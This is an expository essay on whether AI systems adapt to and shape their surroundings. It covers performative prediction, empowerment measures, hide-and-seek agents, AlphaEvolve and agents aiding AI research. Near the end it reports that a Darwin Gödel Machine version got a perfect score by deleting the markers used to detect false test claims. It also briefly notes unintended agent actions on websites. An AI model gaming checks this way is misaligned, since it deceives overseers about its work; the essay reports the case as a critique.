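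They work out the consequences with a biased coin, and the same mathematics fits an invented streaming service that predicts which films will become hits. Suppose that, without predictions, 70% of films with a famous star become hits and 30% of others do. The service promotes films more heavily when its model rates them highly. The model has one adjustable number, θ. It gives a film with a star a 0.5 + θ chance of becoming a hit and any other film a 0.5 − θ chance. The promotion changes the true chances to 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ.

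On the old data, the best θ is 0.20, which gives films with a star a 70% chance of being a hit. Once the service uses this model, 74% of those films become hits. When engineers retrain it, θ rises to 0.24 and the share of hits rises to 74.8%. If they keep retraining, θ settles at 0.25, where the model's prediction of 75% matches the share of those films that become hits.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that it is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining leaves it as it is. A performatively optimal model is the one that does best when each candidate faces the data that it would itself produce. In symbols,

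stable: θ_S minimises the average error of θ on D(θ_S)

optimal: θ_O minimises the average error of θ on D(θ)

D(θ) is the data that appear once people use the model with setting θ. We keep the data fixed while comparing alternatives when we define a stable model, but let the data change with each alternative when we define an optimal one.

| Model | θ | Predicted hits, films with a star | Actual hits | Average squared error |
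|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the old data | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model has the lowest error even though it exaggerates. Its extreme ratings lead the service to promote films with a star even more and other films even less, which makes hits and flops more certain and so easier to predict. This lowers the model's error more than the exaggeration raises it.

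Retraining on the latest data changes which films succeed, but only as a side effect. A method that searches for the optimal model chooses θ partly because of the change θ will cause. If the method's goal is low error, it meets all three conditions for shaping, even if nobody at the service wanted fewer surprise hits.

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain why optimal models are usually much harder to find than stable ones. Engineers can check that a model is stable by retraining it on the data it produces and seeing whether it changes, but to check that it is optimal, they must compare it with every other model on the data that each would produce. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which retraining settles on the model with the highest error, counting each model's effect on the data.

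Sometimes people want a prediction to change the outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give those students extra help. If the help works, the predictions turn out wrong. The model helps improve its environment, but it is the schools that intend the improvement.

### Measuring influence in bits

None of these distinctions measures the amount of influence. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure both an agent's influence on its environment and the environment's influence on the agent. One of its examples is a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever that works more reliably in some rooms than in others. A single room is enough to explain the measure.

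Suppose that the mouse chooses "on" or "off" at random, with equal probability. With probability c, the light matches the mouse's choice. Otherwise, a fair coin flip determines whether the light is on. If we don't know what the mouse chose, the light is equally likely to be on or off, so our uncertainty is one bit. The mouse's influence is how much this uncertainty shrinks when we learn its choice.

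If c is 1, the choice settles the matter, so the influence is 1 bit. If c is 0, the choice says nothing about the light and the influence is 0. If c is 0.5, the light obeys half the time and matches the choice by luck in half of the remaining cases, so it matches 75% of the time. The uncertainty of an outcome with a 75% chance is 0.81 bits, which leaves an influence of 0.19. In general,

influence = 1 − H((1 + c)/2), where H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

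| c, the chance that the light obeys | How often the light matches the choice | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 bits |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.05 bits |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 0.75 | 87.5% | 0.46 bits |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.71 bits |
| 1 | 100% | 1 bit |

A switch that works half the time gives the mouse less than a fifth of the influence of a perfect one.

Over a longer period, the mouse may also react to the light, so that each influences the other. An ordinary measure of association would combine the two directions. Directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990, measures them separately, one step at a time. To measure the mouse's influence on the light, we predict the light's next state from its own past, then add what the mouse has done so far and record how much our uncertainty falls. The sum of these reductions over all the steps is the directed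 information from the mouse to the light. For the opposite direction, we predict the mouse's next action from its past actions and record how much adding the light's past reduces our uncertainty.

I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

A stands for the actions, O for the observations and i for the step. The term after Σ is how much knowing the actions so far reduces our uncertainty about the current observation when we already know the earlier observations.

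Abel and colleagues define empowerment as the directed information from an agent's actions to its observations, and plasticity as the directed information from its observations to its actions. Empowerment is the older idea, introduced in 2005 to measure how much control an agent has over what it will sense. A car with a full tank has more empowerment than a car with an empty one because it can bring about more outcomes. Plasticity in this sense is a property of behaviour. It is related to, but different from, the ability to keep learning, which Dohare and colleagues found networks could lose.

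Each definition has an actual and a potential version. We can measure the influence that a mouse with one habit has in that room, or find the most influence any mouse could have there by taking the maximum over all possible habits. Similarly, an agent's potential plasticity is its maximum plasticity over a set of environments it might face.

### The mirror and the limit

An agent turns observations into actions, and an environment turns actions into observations, so if we swap the labels "action" and "observation", each becomes the other. From this, Abel and colleagues derive that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. They call this result the mirror. When Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's actions are Bob's observations, so her influence over him is the extent to which he responds to her. Even the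 most capable agent therefore has zero empowerment in an environment that doesn't respond to anything it does.

An agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same period cannot add up to more than a fixed number of bits per step, so a high value of one limits the other. The maximum depends on how many actions and observations are possible. With one switch and one light, it is 1 bit.

To see why, suppose the mouse copies the light's last state with probability q and otherwise chooses at random. The table gives its actual influence in each direction over a long run.

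| Light obeys (c) | Mouse copies (q) | Empowerment per step | Plasticity per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Never | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Never | Always | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Half the time | Never | 0.19 bits | 0 bits |
| Half the time | Half the time | 0.14 bits | 0.14 bits |
| Half the time | Always | 0 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Always | Always | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A press of the switch carries at most one bit, so the more it depends on what the mouse has just seen, the less room it has for a fresh choice that could affect the light. A press that simply repeats what the mouse saw leaves no room for one. In the last row, the mouse and the light copy each other, so the light never changes and neither has any measurable influence.

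This result is compatible with premise 1, which asks for adaptation and shaping together, because the limit applies only to influence over the same period. A mouse can spend the morning learning how the light behaves in a room where the lever does nothing, and the afternoon in a room where the lever works. The limit also rises with the number of possible actions and observations. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) derives a similar limit for any channel of limited capacity that an agent uses for both adaptation and shaping, and suggests that a designer could widen the channel or give each its own.

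### What a frozen Go program scores

A Go program has at most 362 moves to choose from, so one move carries at most about 8.5 bits (log₂ 362). Suppose a program with frozen weights plays an opponent whose moves it cannot predict. It responds differently to different moves, so its observations influence its actions and its plasticity is above zero. If it also picks some of its opening moves at random, as AlphaGo Zero did in training, and the opponent's replies depend on those moves, its empowerment is also above zero.

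The randomness is necessary because a program that always chooses the same move in the same situation has zero actual empowerment, even in a game that it wins easily. Anyone who knows the opponent's moves can work out the program's, so the program's moves add no information. Potential empowerment avoids this odd result because it measures what the best possible player could do in the program's place.

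Abel and colleagues speculate that something is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. The frozen Go program can meet that standard, and a thermostat probably can too on the potential reading. Critics who say that AlphaGo Zero neither adapts to nor shapes its environment must therefore mean something stronger by "adapt" and "shape" than being influenced by the environment and influencing it.

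The formal account offers a stronger measure of adaptation. Abel and colleagues generalised directed information so that the observations and the actions can come from different periods, which lets us measure how much the observations in one game influence the actions in the next. This influence is zero for a frozen program that keeps nothing between games, as long as its opponent also starts each game afresh. It is presumably above zero for Shin Jin-seo, who changed his approach after losing to KataGo. It would also be above zero for a language-model agent whose choices depend on notes from an earlier game, even though its weights never change.

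The other option is to measure how observations affect the agent's policy instead of its individual actions. AlphaGo Zero scores zero on this measure too if we define its policy as whatever its weights and search prescribe. For other systems, the score depends on what we count as a change of policy, the same difficulty that arose in defining continual learning. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, recommends reporting plasticity together with the size or number of weight updates, because an agent that merely reacts can also have high plasticity. That would correctly separate a frozen Go program from one that is still training, but it would miss the adaptation of LocoFormer, which recovered from a locked knee with its weights frozen.

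A system can score above zero on even these stronger measures without improving. KataGo responded to its adversary's moves throughout a thousand games, so its plasticity was above zero, but its play got no better. A program that learned the wrong lesson from every defeat would also score above zero when plasticity is measured from one game to the next. Adaptation, as defined earlier, also requires performance to recover or improve, which we have to check separately.

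Kirsh's distinction suggests a stricter version of empowerment, which would measure an agent's influence on the network of possible states and actions instead of on its next observation. AlphaGo Zero would score zero bits because none of its 362 moves changes the rules of Go. This measure is probably close to what the critics mean by shaping, but a human champion who could only place stones would also score zero.

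### Influence without purpose

An agent that maximises these quantities may not behave sensibly. In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) built an agent whose only aim was high plasticity and let it choose between a room where it could move freely and one where every action sent it to a random square. It chose the random room, where its actions made no difference but every step gave it something new to react to. In a smaller test, their method produced an agent with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. Their method optimises a step-by-step version of plasticity that can differ from the full definition, but we would expect an agent maximising the full definition to prefer noise too.

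Empowerment has the same problem. Csaky describes a robot that has full control of a light switch but never finds out whether a hidden latch is open. If its task is to get through the door, controlling the light does not help. Csaky proposes counting control over something only if changing it would help the agent learn what it needs to know or improve its results at the task. This ties the measure to a purpose again, but someone then has to specify the task.

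The measure also doesn't distinguish harmful influence from other influence, so it would count air pollution, which Sternberg considers a failure of intelligence.

Another limit of the definitions, as Abel and colleagues point out, is that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, where the same actions always lead to the same observations. If the invented puzzle game from earlier, in which grey lines block movement, contains no chance, the agent's button presses fully determine what appears on the screen. The screens then add no information to a record of the presses, so the agent scores zero, although it has discovered a rule and changed its behaviour in response.

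The score depends on how we describe the situation. If someone picks the game at random from a hundred deterministic ones, the screens show which game the agent has received, and its total plasticity can reach about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100). Yet the agent and the game it plays may be exactly the same as before. Abel and colleagues suggest instead measuring how much observations influence an agent's memory or beliefs. For example, an agent that remembers only its last five observations may be unable to predict even a deterministic world.

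Researchers also need practical ways to estimate these quantities, since nobody can list every possible history of a real system. Abel and colleagues leave this to future work. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) offers a method for one side of the problem, estimating how strongly a language-model agent's actions affect the underlying state of its environment, averaged over the states the agent visits. It proposes the result as a stand-in for general capability, because an agent that can bring about many different outcomes will on average collect more reward if rewards are spread evenly over the possible outcomes. In most real tasks, however, a few outcomes matter far more than the rest.

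## Whether AI systems already shape their surroundings

Researchers cannot yet measure the influence of most deployed AI systems in bits, but they can check whether a system meets the three conditions for shaping: it changed something outside itself, the change helped its goal, and it acted because of that benefit. Critics who object that people determine the system's setting will also want to know who chose the goal and who decided to keep the change.

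### Shelters in a simulator

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an early case, in which teams of up to three hiders and three seekers were trained to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with boxes, ramps and walls. The agents could walk, drag objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. For the first 40% of each game the seekers could not move, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

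After that, every hider received a reward of 1 at each step if all the hiders were out of sight, and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost reward for straying too far from the play area, but they received no reward for touching boxes or ramps. Over hundreds of millions of games, their behaviour went through six stages.

| Stage | Team that changed | New behaviour |
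|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 2 | Hiders | Drag boxes together or into doorways and lock them, making a shelter |
| 3 | Seekers | Push a ramp against the shelter and climb over the wall |
| 4 | Hiders | Take the ramps into the shelter or lock them before the seekers can move |
| 5 | Seekers | Climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride the box to the shelter |
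| 6 | Hiders | Lock all the boxes and ramps in place during the preparation time |

Agents could ride a box because the simulator let them push themselves along even when they were not standing on the floor. An agent on top of a box could grab it and move both across the room. The researchers had not known that the simulator allowed this.

Building a shelter meets all three conditions. The hiders moved objects, the walls kept them out of sight, and training strengthened the behaviour because it hid them. When seekers learned to use ramps, a plain shelter stopped working and the hiders began dealing with the ramps first. But they changed slowly, taking about 132 million games to reach the fourth stage with the researchers' standard settings. A hider with frozen weights would probably have kept building the old shelter, much as Wilsson's beavers kept piling material over a loudspeaker.

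The hiders learned by reinforcement learning and self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did. The important difference was that their setting had movable objects and a reward that made moving them worthwhile. This supports the prediction by Silver and his co-authors that a learner in a richer environment can come to shape that environment without being programmed to. Roitblat's point about basic actions still holds, since people supplied the ability to drag and lock. The simulator was also a fixed setting, and no shelter outlasted the game in which the hiders built it.

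The agents' skills only partly carried over to other tasks. Baker and colleagues gave them five new tests in the same kind of world, such as locking boxes in a particular order. In three of the five, agents trained on hide-and-seek learned faster and ended with more reward than agents that started from random weights or had been trained through curiosity-driven exploration.

### Code that later agents will use

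Software agents make changes that last longer. Suppose an agent repairing a program spends an hour discovering that one test fails only when it runs across midnight. It writes a short script that sets the clock and repeats the test, and saves the script with the rest of the code. A week later, another agent with no memory of this work meets a similar fault and uses the script to find the cause in a minute. In Kirsh's terms, the first agent added a link to the network of states and actions.

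Voyager, the agent that keeps a library of programs for tasks it has mastered, shows the same effect in the building game Minecraft. Starting in a new world with no items, it solved unfamiliar tasks faster with its library than without it. The library also helped an agent that had not written it, so it is harder to dismiss as merely part of Voyager's own memory.

Such changes are now very common at AI companies. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, where merging means accepting a change into the company's shared code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He estimates that coding agents alone more than doubled what each researcher could get done,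 if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Some of his colleagues disagree.

The volume of code shows that agents influence their environment, but not how much of that influence is shaping. An agent may add a feature at an engineer's request and leave the code harder for the next agent to understand. The midnight script is a better example because it makes later work easier, though we would still need to know why the agent saved it. If people instructed it to leave useful tools behind, they supplied part of the purpose.

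AI agents also make changes that people do not want. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites.

### AlphaEvolve and the computers behind it

AlphaEvolve, a system for finding better programs that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, has improved the data centres and training code behind the kind of language model it uses. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer first supplies instructions, an initial version of the program and an evaluator, which is another program that scores each candidate. AlphaEvolve then picks programs from its database and has language models propose changes to them. It runs the new versions and adds those that work and score highest to the database. It also keeps programs that differ in length or structure, so that the database does not fill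 with near copies.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model as the source of mutations and the evaluator as the test of fitness. The comparison is limited because AlphaEvolve's user typically writes the evaluator, while no one writes the test of fitness in nature.

One of its successes concerns the way Google assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory while most of its processors are idle is wasted, because no further job will fit on it. AlphaEvolve found a short rule that gives each machine a score:

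score = −(x + y + x/y + y/x)

Here x is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would use, and y is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 8 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so x and y are both 0.25 and its score is −2.5. Machine B has 4 processors and 40 gigabytes free, so x is 0.5, y is 0.1 and its score is −5.8. The rule chooses A, where the job uses the same share of both resources. On B, the job would have left 36 gigabytes of memory free but only 2 processors.

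Novikov and colleagues, who introduced the system in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), measured these gains:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Measured gain |
|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity on average |
| Code that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training | 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1% |
| Code for attention, a central operation in language models | Up to 32.5% faster |

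In a fleet of a million identical machines, 0.7% would be 7,000 extra machines. The training result was more modest. If the matrix code ran 23% faster and total training time fell by only 1%, that code must have taken about a twentieth of the training time, so speeding it up could not have helped much more. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents for science, also lists hardware circuit design among the areas AlphaEvolve has worked in.

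AlphaEvolve used Gemini models to write its candidate programs, so faster training of Gemini helps Google build the models that a later AlphaEvolve will use. The hiders had no such feedback loop, and the change lasts. But within a run, AlphaEvolve favoured programs with high scores. Faster matrix code was the goal itself, not a way to make another goal easier, such as helping its successors. Google's engineers saw how the result would help the next generation of models.

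They also decided what to keep. For assigning jobs, they preferred AlphaEvolve's rule to one from deep reinforcement learning, partly because a person could read and correct it.

Choosing the goal takes more work than stating what one wants. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics worked for many months on their descriptions of the problem. They kept discovering constraints they had not thought to state, often from seeing AlphaEvolve's results. This fits Roitblat's account, since people were still working out how to represent the problem. But the results also helped the experts learn what they wanted, so the goal did not come entirely from them.

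### Agents that help build the next model

Language-model agents now do part of the work of building their successors, so the environment they change is the laboratory. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides that work into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training.

OpenAI has measured how much of it agents can finish. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company estimated these success rates for tasks that its researchers handed to agents and that the agents completed without help:

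| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both the agents and the tasks changed over those months. Researchers may have learned to hand over the work that agents do well, in which case the figures reflect better delegation as well as better models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

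Agents have already changed how OpenAI runs. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described them as especially good at finding faults in the company's research infrastructure. Several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. By October, agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, though running time is a poor measure of the work's quality.

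OpenAI wrote that its staff still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

However, the division between human ideas and machine labour is becoming less clear. In interviews described by The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and said that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they had examined. But they said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining is the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. One researcher had "no confidence"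 of keeping an edge in ideas.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the share of AI research and development that AI performs itself. Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. The measure gives more weight to tasks that would take people longer, and it relies partly on ratings by Claude. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, chose how to repair it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer to decide whether to put it into use.

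#### How much faster research has become

Between August and October 2026, METR investigated whether such help was speeding up progress at Anthropic. It spent eleven weeks on internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

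Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 if models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. But nobody ran a comparison laboratory without AI, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check the acceleration better than its cause. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

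If AI assistance did double the pace of progress, it must have helped researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the removed evidence. Models improve partly through better algorithms and partly through more computing power for training. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If computing power still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three to double the total to four.

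Researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, which gives

algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling the left side with the same computing power for experiments takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a range of about four to nine, then raises the estimate to roughly ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

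The result depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, the same tripling would take only about five times as much labour. Even that would be a large change to the environment in which the next model develops.

| Case | What changed | Who chose the goal | Who accepted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | Boxes and ramps in a simulator | Researchers, through the reward | Nobody, since it took effect at once |
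| Coding agents | Shared code and tools | The people who assign the work | The people who merge the code |
| AlphaEvolve | Data-centre and training code | Engineers, through the evaluator | The evaluator, then engineers |
| Research agents | Code, experiments and infrastructure for new models | Researchers and managers | Researchers and managers |

AI systems have therefore changed their environment in ways that help later AI systems. This contradicts premise 3 if the premise means that AI systems leave their surroundings unchanged. But in the real-world cases, people set the overall goal and usually approved the result, so critics can still argue that the agents were carrying out changes people had decided on.

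### New uses for a screwdriver

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Roli, a computer scientist, and the biologists Jaeger and Kauffman argue that no algorithm can take over the human part of these projects.

1. An organism has to keep itself alive, so some things are good or bad for it and it has goals of its own.
2. What an object offers an organism, which they call an affordance, depends on those goals.
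3. Nobody can list in advance all the uses that an object might have.
4. An algorithm works only within a space of possibilities that someone has defined in advance.
5. General intelligence requires finding and using new affordances.

They conclude that only organisms can take advantage of new affordances, and that AI research cannot reach true general intelligence as long as it relies on algorithms.

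Kauffman often illustrates the third step with a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, hold a door open or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. No physical description of the screwdriver lists all its uses, because a new use may depend on a goal or another object that does not exist yet.

This would explain all the results above. The hiders did things their designers had not expected, but the simulator's code already determined every position a box could take. AlphaEvolve found programs that scored better on an evaluator somebody else had written. On this account, the machines searched among possibilities that people had defined, whereas the first person to use a screwdriver as a spear creates a new possibility.

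This objection overlaps with Nadin's, since both distinguish living things from machines. But this one is easier to examine because it specifies an ability that machines supposedly lack and gives a reason why.

### A list nobody has to write

The reason depends on the move from the third step to the fourth. Nobody can list every use of a screwdriver, but an algorithm does not need a list. As with the basic actions in Roitblat's objection, a few parts can combine in more ways than anyone could write down. For example, English has a limited alphabet, yet people still use it to write sentences nobody had imagined before.

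Box riding is a small example. The researchers gave the agents actions for moving and grabbing objects, but no action for riding a box. The agents discovered that use because it helped them see the hiders, which fits the description of an affordance in the objection.

Roli and colleagues could answer that the box and its movements already existed in the simulator as numbers, so the agents discovered nothing outside the given space. But that objection seems to disqualify crows too, because the laws of physics already allowed a bent twig to pull an insect from a hole before any crow made one. The crows and the agents both found a new use for something that was already possible.

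A more defensible claim is that present systems find new uses for things less reliably than people do. The hiders and seekers needed millions of games, and AlphaEvolve can recognise a new use only if its evaluator rewards it. In a run meant to shorten a program, nothing would lead AlphaEvolve to detect that a failed candidate was a good random-number generator, whereas a programmer might notice immediately. This is a real weakness, but it concerns how much a system can observe and evaluate at once, and it does not follow from the system being an algorithm.

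### Where goals come from

A common answer to the first step is that people did not choose their basic goals either. Evolution gave us hunger, fear and an interest in other people, and families and schools added more. If a goal has to originate in an agent to count as its own, people have few goals of their own. This answers critics who reject a machine's goals only because somebody else supplied them.

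It is weaker against the biologists' own reason, which is that an organism has to maintain itself. A hungry bird that makes no effort to find food dies, while a language model that fails a task loses nothing that its continued existence depends on. The bird inherited its hunger from its ancestors, but the hunger is still its own because the bird must act on it to survive. Jaeger develops the point about self-maintenance in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), where he compares living and algorithmic systems and concludes that artificial agents are not proper agents and will not become so.

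But the argument about intelligence does not obviously need such a strong sense of "own". A doctor with no personal stake in a patient's recovery can still invent a new use for a surgical instrument. To show that machines cannot shape their environment, Roli and colleagues would have to explain why a goal cannot guide the same search unless the agent has a stake in its own survival. They give good reasons to think that organisms and machines have goals in different ways, but the hiders' shelters show that a supplied reward can be enough to make an agent build something useful.

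Another answer is that agents choose their own subgoals. Nobody told the hiders to lock the ramps, and Claude had to decide how to diagnose and test the broken pipeline. Similarly, an engineer whose manager asks for a faster website may decide to replace the database, and we would still say she shaped the system even though her manager set the target.

This answer is convincing for shaping, which requires an agent to serve a goal, whoever set that goal. But it leaves out people's ability to question the goal itself. The engineer can decide that speed is the wrong target, argue for a better one, or resign and start another company. Choosing steps towards a goal does not show that an agent can judge whether the goal is worth having. OpenAI found that high-level planning was a minimal part of its agents' output, which suggests that agents had rarely taken on this work by August 2026. People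 also reserved these decisions for themselves, so the finding does not show how well agents would have made them.

### Open-ended systems

Some researchers aim directly at this gap by building systems that keep producing new problems as well as solutions. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define an open-ended system by its effect on an observer. The observer studies the things the system has made so far and tries to predict a later one. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after studying the first t items. The system is open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable:

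novel: for every T after t, there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

learnable: ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T

With a fixed amount of study, products further ahead eventually become harder for the observer to predict, but studying more of the history always makes a given product easier to predict. White noise fails the test because studying it does not make it easier to predict, and a machine that repeats one pattern fails because its products soon become predictable.

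Even AlphaGo was open-ended within its narrow field by this definition, since it kept finding ways to play that surprised experts and that they could learn from. The definition is therefore useful for measuring novelty, but it is a poor answer to the objection about goals, because AlphaGo's only goal was to win at Go.

POET, a system that Uber's researchers built in 2019, invents its own training tasks, which are obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. It makes random changes to existing courses, discards the resulting courses that are far too easy or too hard, and trains a walker on each of the rest. It also tries walkers from one course on the others. Some walkers learned this way to cross difficult courses on which direct training had failed, because skills from an unrelated course turned out to be useful. Nobody chose the sequence of courses, though the researchers chose the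 kinds of obstacle, such as gaps and stumps, and the rule for deciding which courses to keep.

Language models let such a system invent a wider range of things. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program while the language model inside it stays unchanged. The system tested each new version on a set of programming problems and kept an archive of working versions, including weaker ones that might lead to better ones later. Over 80 rounds, the best version's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults. The agent had added better tools for viewing and editing files, and a way to generate and compare several solutions.

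The selection process kept these tools because they made the agent's later tasks easier. As with an agent's notes, this is shaping if we count the program as part of the environment and adaptation if we don't. Either way, the researchers chose SWE-bench as the measure of success, and the system had no way to replace it with something better.

It did find a way around another measure. The researchers asked it to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have run tests, and they used markers in the agent's output to detect false claims. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers. Like Chen's imaginary laundry robot, which dirtied clean clothes, it had changed the conditions of its task without getting better at what people wanted. A system free to revise its goals would come closer to what Roli and colleagues think only organisms can do, but its developers would need some other way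 to tell a better goal from one that was just easier to reach.

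## When lasting adaptation might arrive

Forecasts for adaptive AI range from 2026 to after 2050, partly because forecasters have different achievements in mind. Most mean one of four milestones. Each milestone needs a test that outsiders could observe, or nobody can tell whether a forecast came true.

| Milestone | Test | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mastering an unfamiliar environment in one session | The agent completes new tasks without instructions about as efficiently as people do | Met for games on a screen, not for robots in ordinary homes |
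| Keeping and revising skills over months of work | The agent improves at a job about as much as a new employee, including when the job changes | Not met |
| Altering its surroundings for a goal that people set | The agent changes something outside itself because the change serves the goal | Met in simulators and in companies' software |
| Choosing goals unaided | The agent picks a worthwhile problem that nobody gave it, and drops goals that turn out to be poor ones | Not met |

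The evidence for games is the near-perfect scores achieved since September on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games. Homes are harder. Brooks (2026) points out in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that four-year-olds can walk around a cluttered house they have never visited and open doors with unfamiliar handles. He knew of no home robot, even in a laboratory, that could cross such a house and manage a single step.

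The ideal test of skills that last over months would put an agent and a new employee in the same job for half a year, give them the same feedback, and change some of the rules halfway through. Nobody has published such a trial. In shorter tests, such as Continual Learning Bench, agents gained only modestly from experience. SlopCodeBench, a 2026 benchmark listed in gwern.net's *'continual learning' directory*, measures how coding agents get worse over long iterative tasks.

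The hiders' shelters, AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs, and agents' repairs to research software are evidence that AI systems can meet the milestone of altering their surroundings.

Choosing goals is the hardest of the four to test. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the Einstein Test, proposed by Hassabis. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be astonishing, but if the testers asked for a theory of gravity, they would have chosen the problem for the system, whereas Einstein chose it himself. To test goal choice, they would have to give the system the physics of 1911 without telling it what problem to solve.

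When lasting adaptation arrives depends partly on whether people hand decisions about goals over to AI systems. So far, people have kept most of these decisions, and a company might have good reasons to keep them.

### How older forecasts turned out

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about driverless cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year. His latest update is *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), published in the middle of the year.

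| Driverless taxi services | Not before | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Correct |
| In 10 major US cities | 2025 | Correct, since Waymo served five at the end of 2025 |
| In 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Brooks has already marked it correct |
| Picking up and dropping off anywhere within part of one major city | 2032 | Open, according to Brooks |
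| On every street in Greenwich Village and in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Open |

Brooks marked the fifty-city prediction correct early because he expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026 and saw no way for it to grow fivefold in 2027. He underestimated its growth, since Waymo had reached 14 cities by September. It would still have to more than triple that number by the end of 2027 to reach fifty.

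The prediction for 2032 is more doubtful. In January 2025, eight years before his date, Brooks acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He did not count it because remote staff help the cars and because the service is less flexible than a human driver about where it stops. But he now accepts remote help when judging the fifty-city prediction. Both predictions would stand if he applied the strict rule to each, but the 2032 prediction would probably have failed under the looser rule.

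His scoring also favours cautious predictions. A prediction that something will not happen before 2028 is correct if it happens in 2029, in 2090 or never, so a long list of successes does not show that he can say when things will happen.

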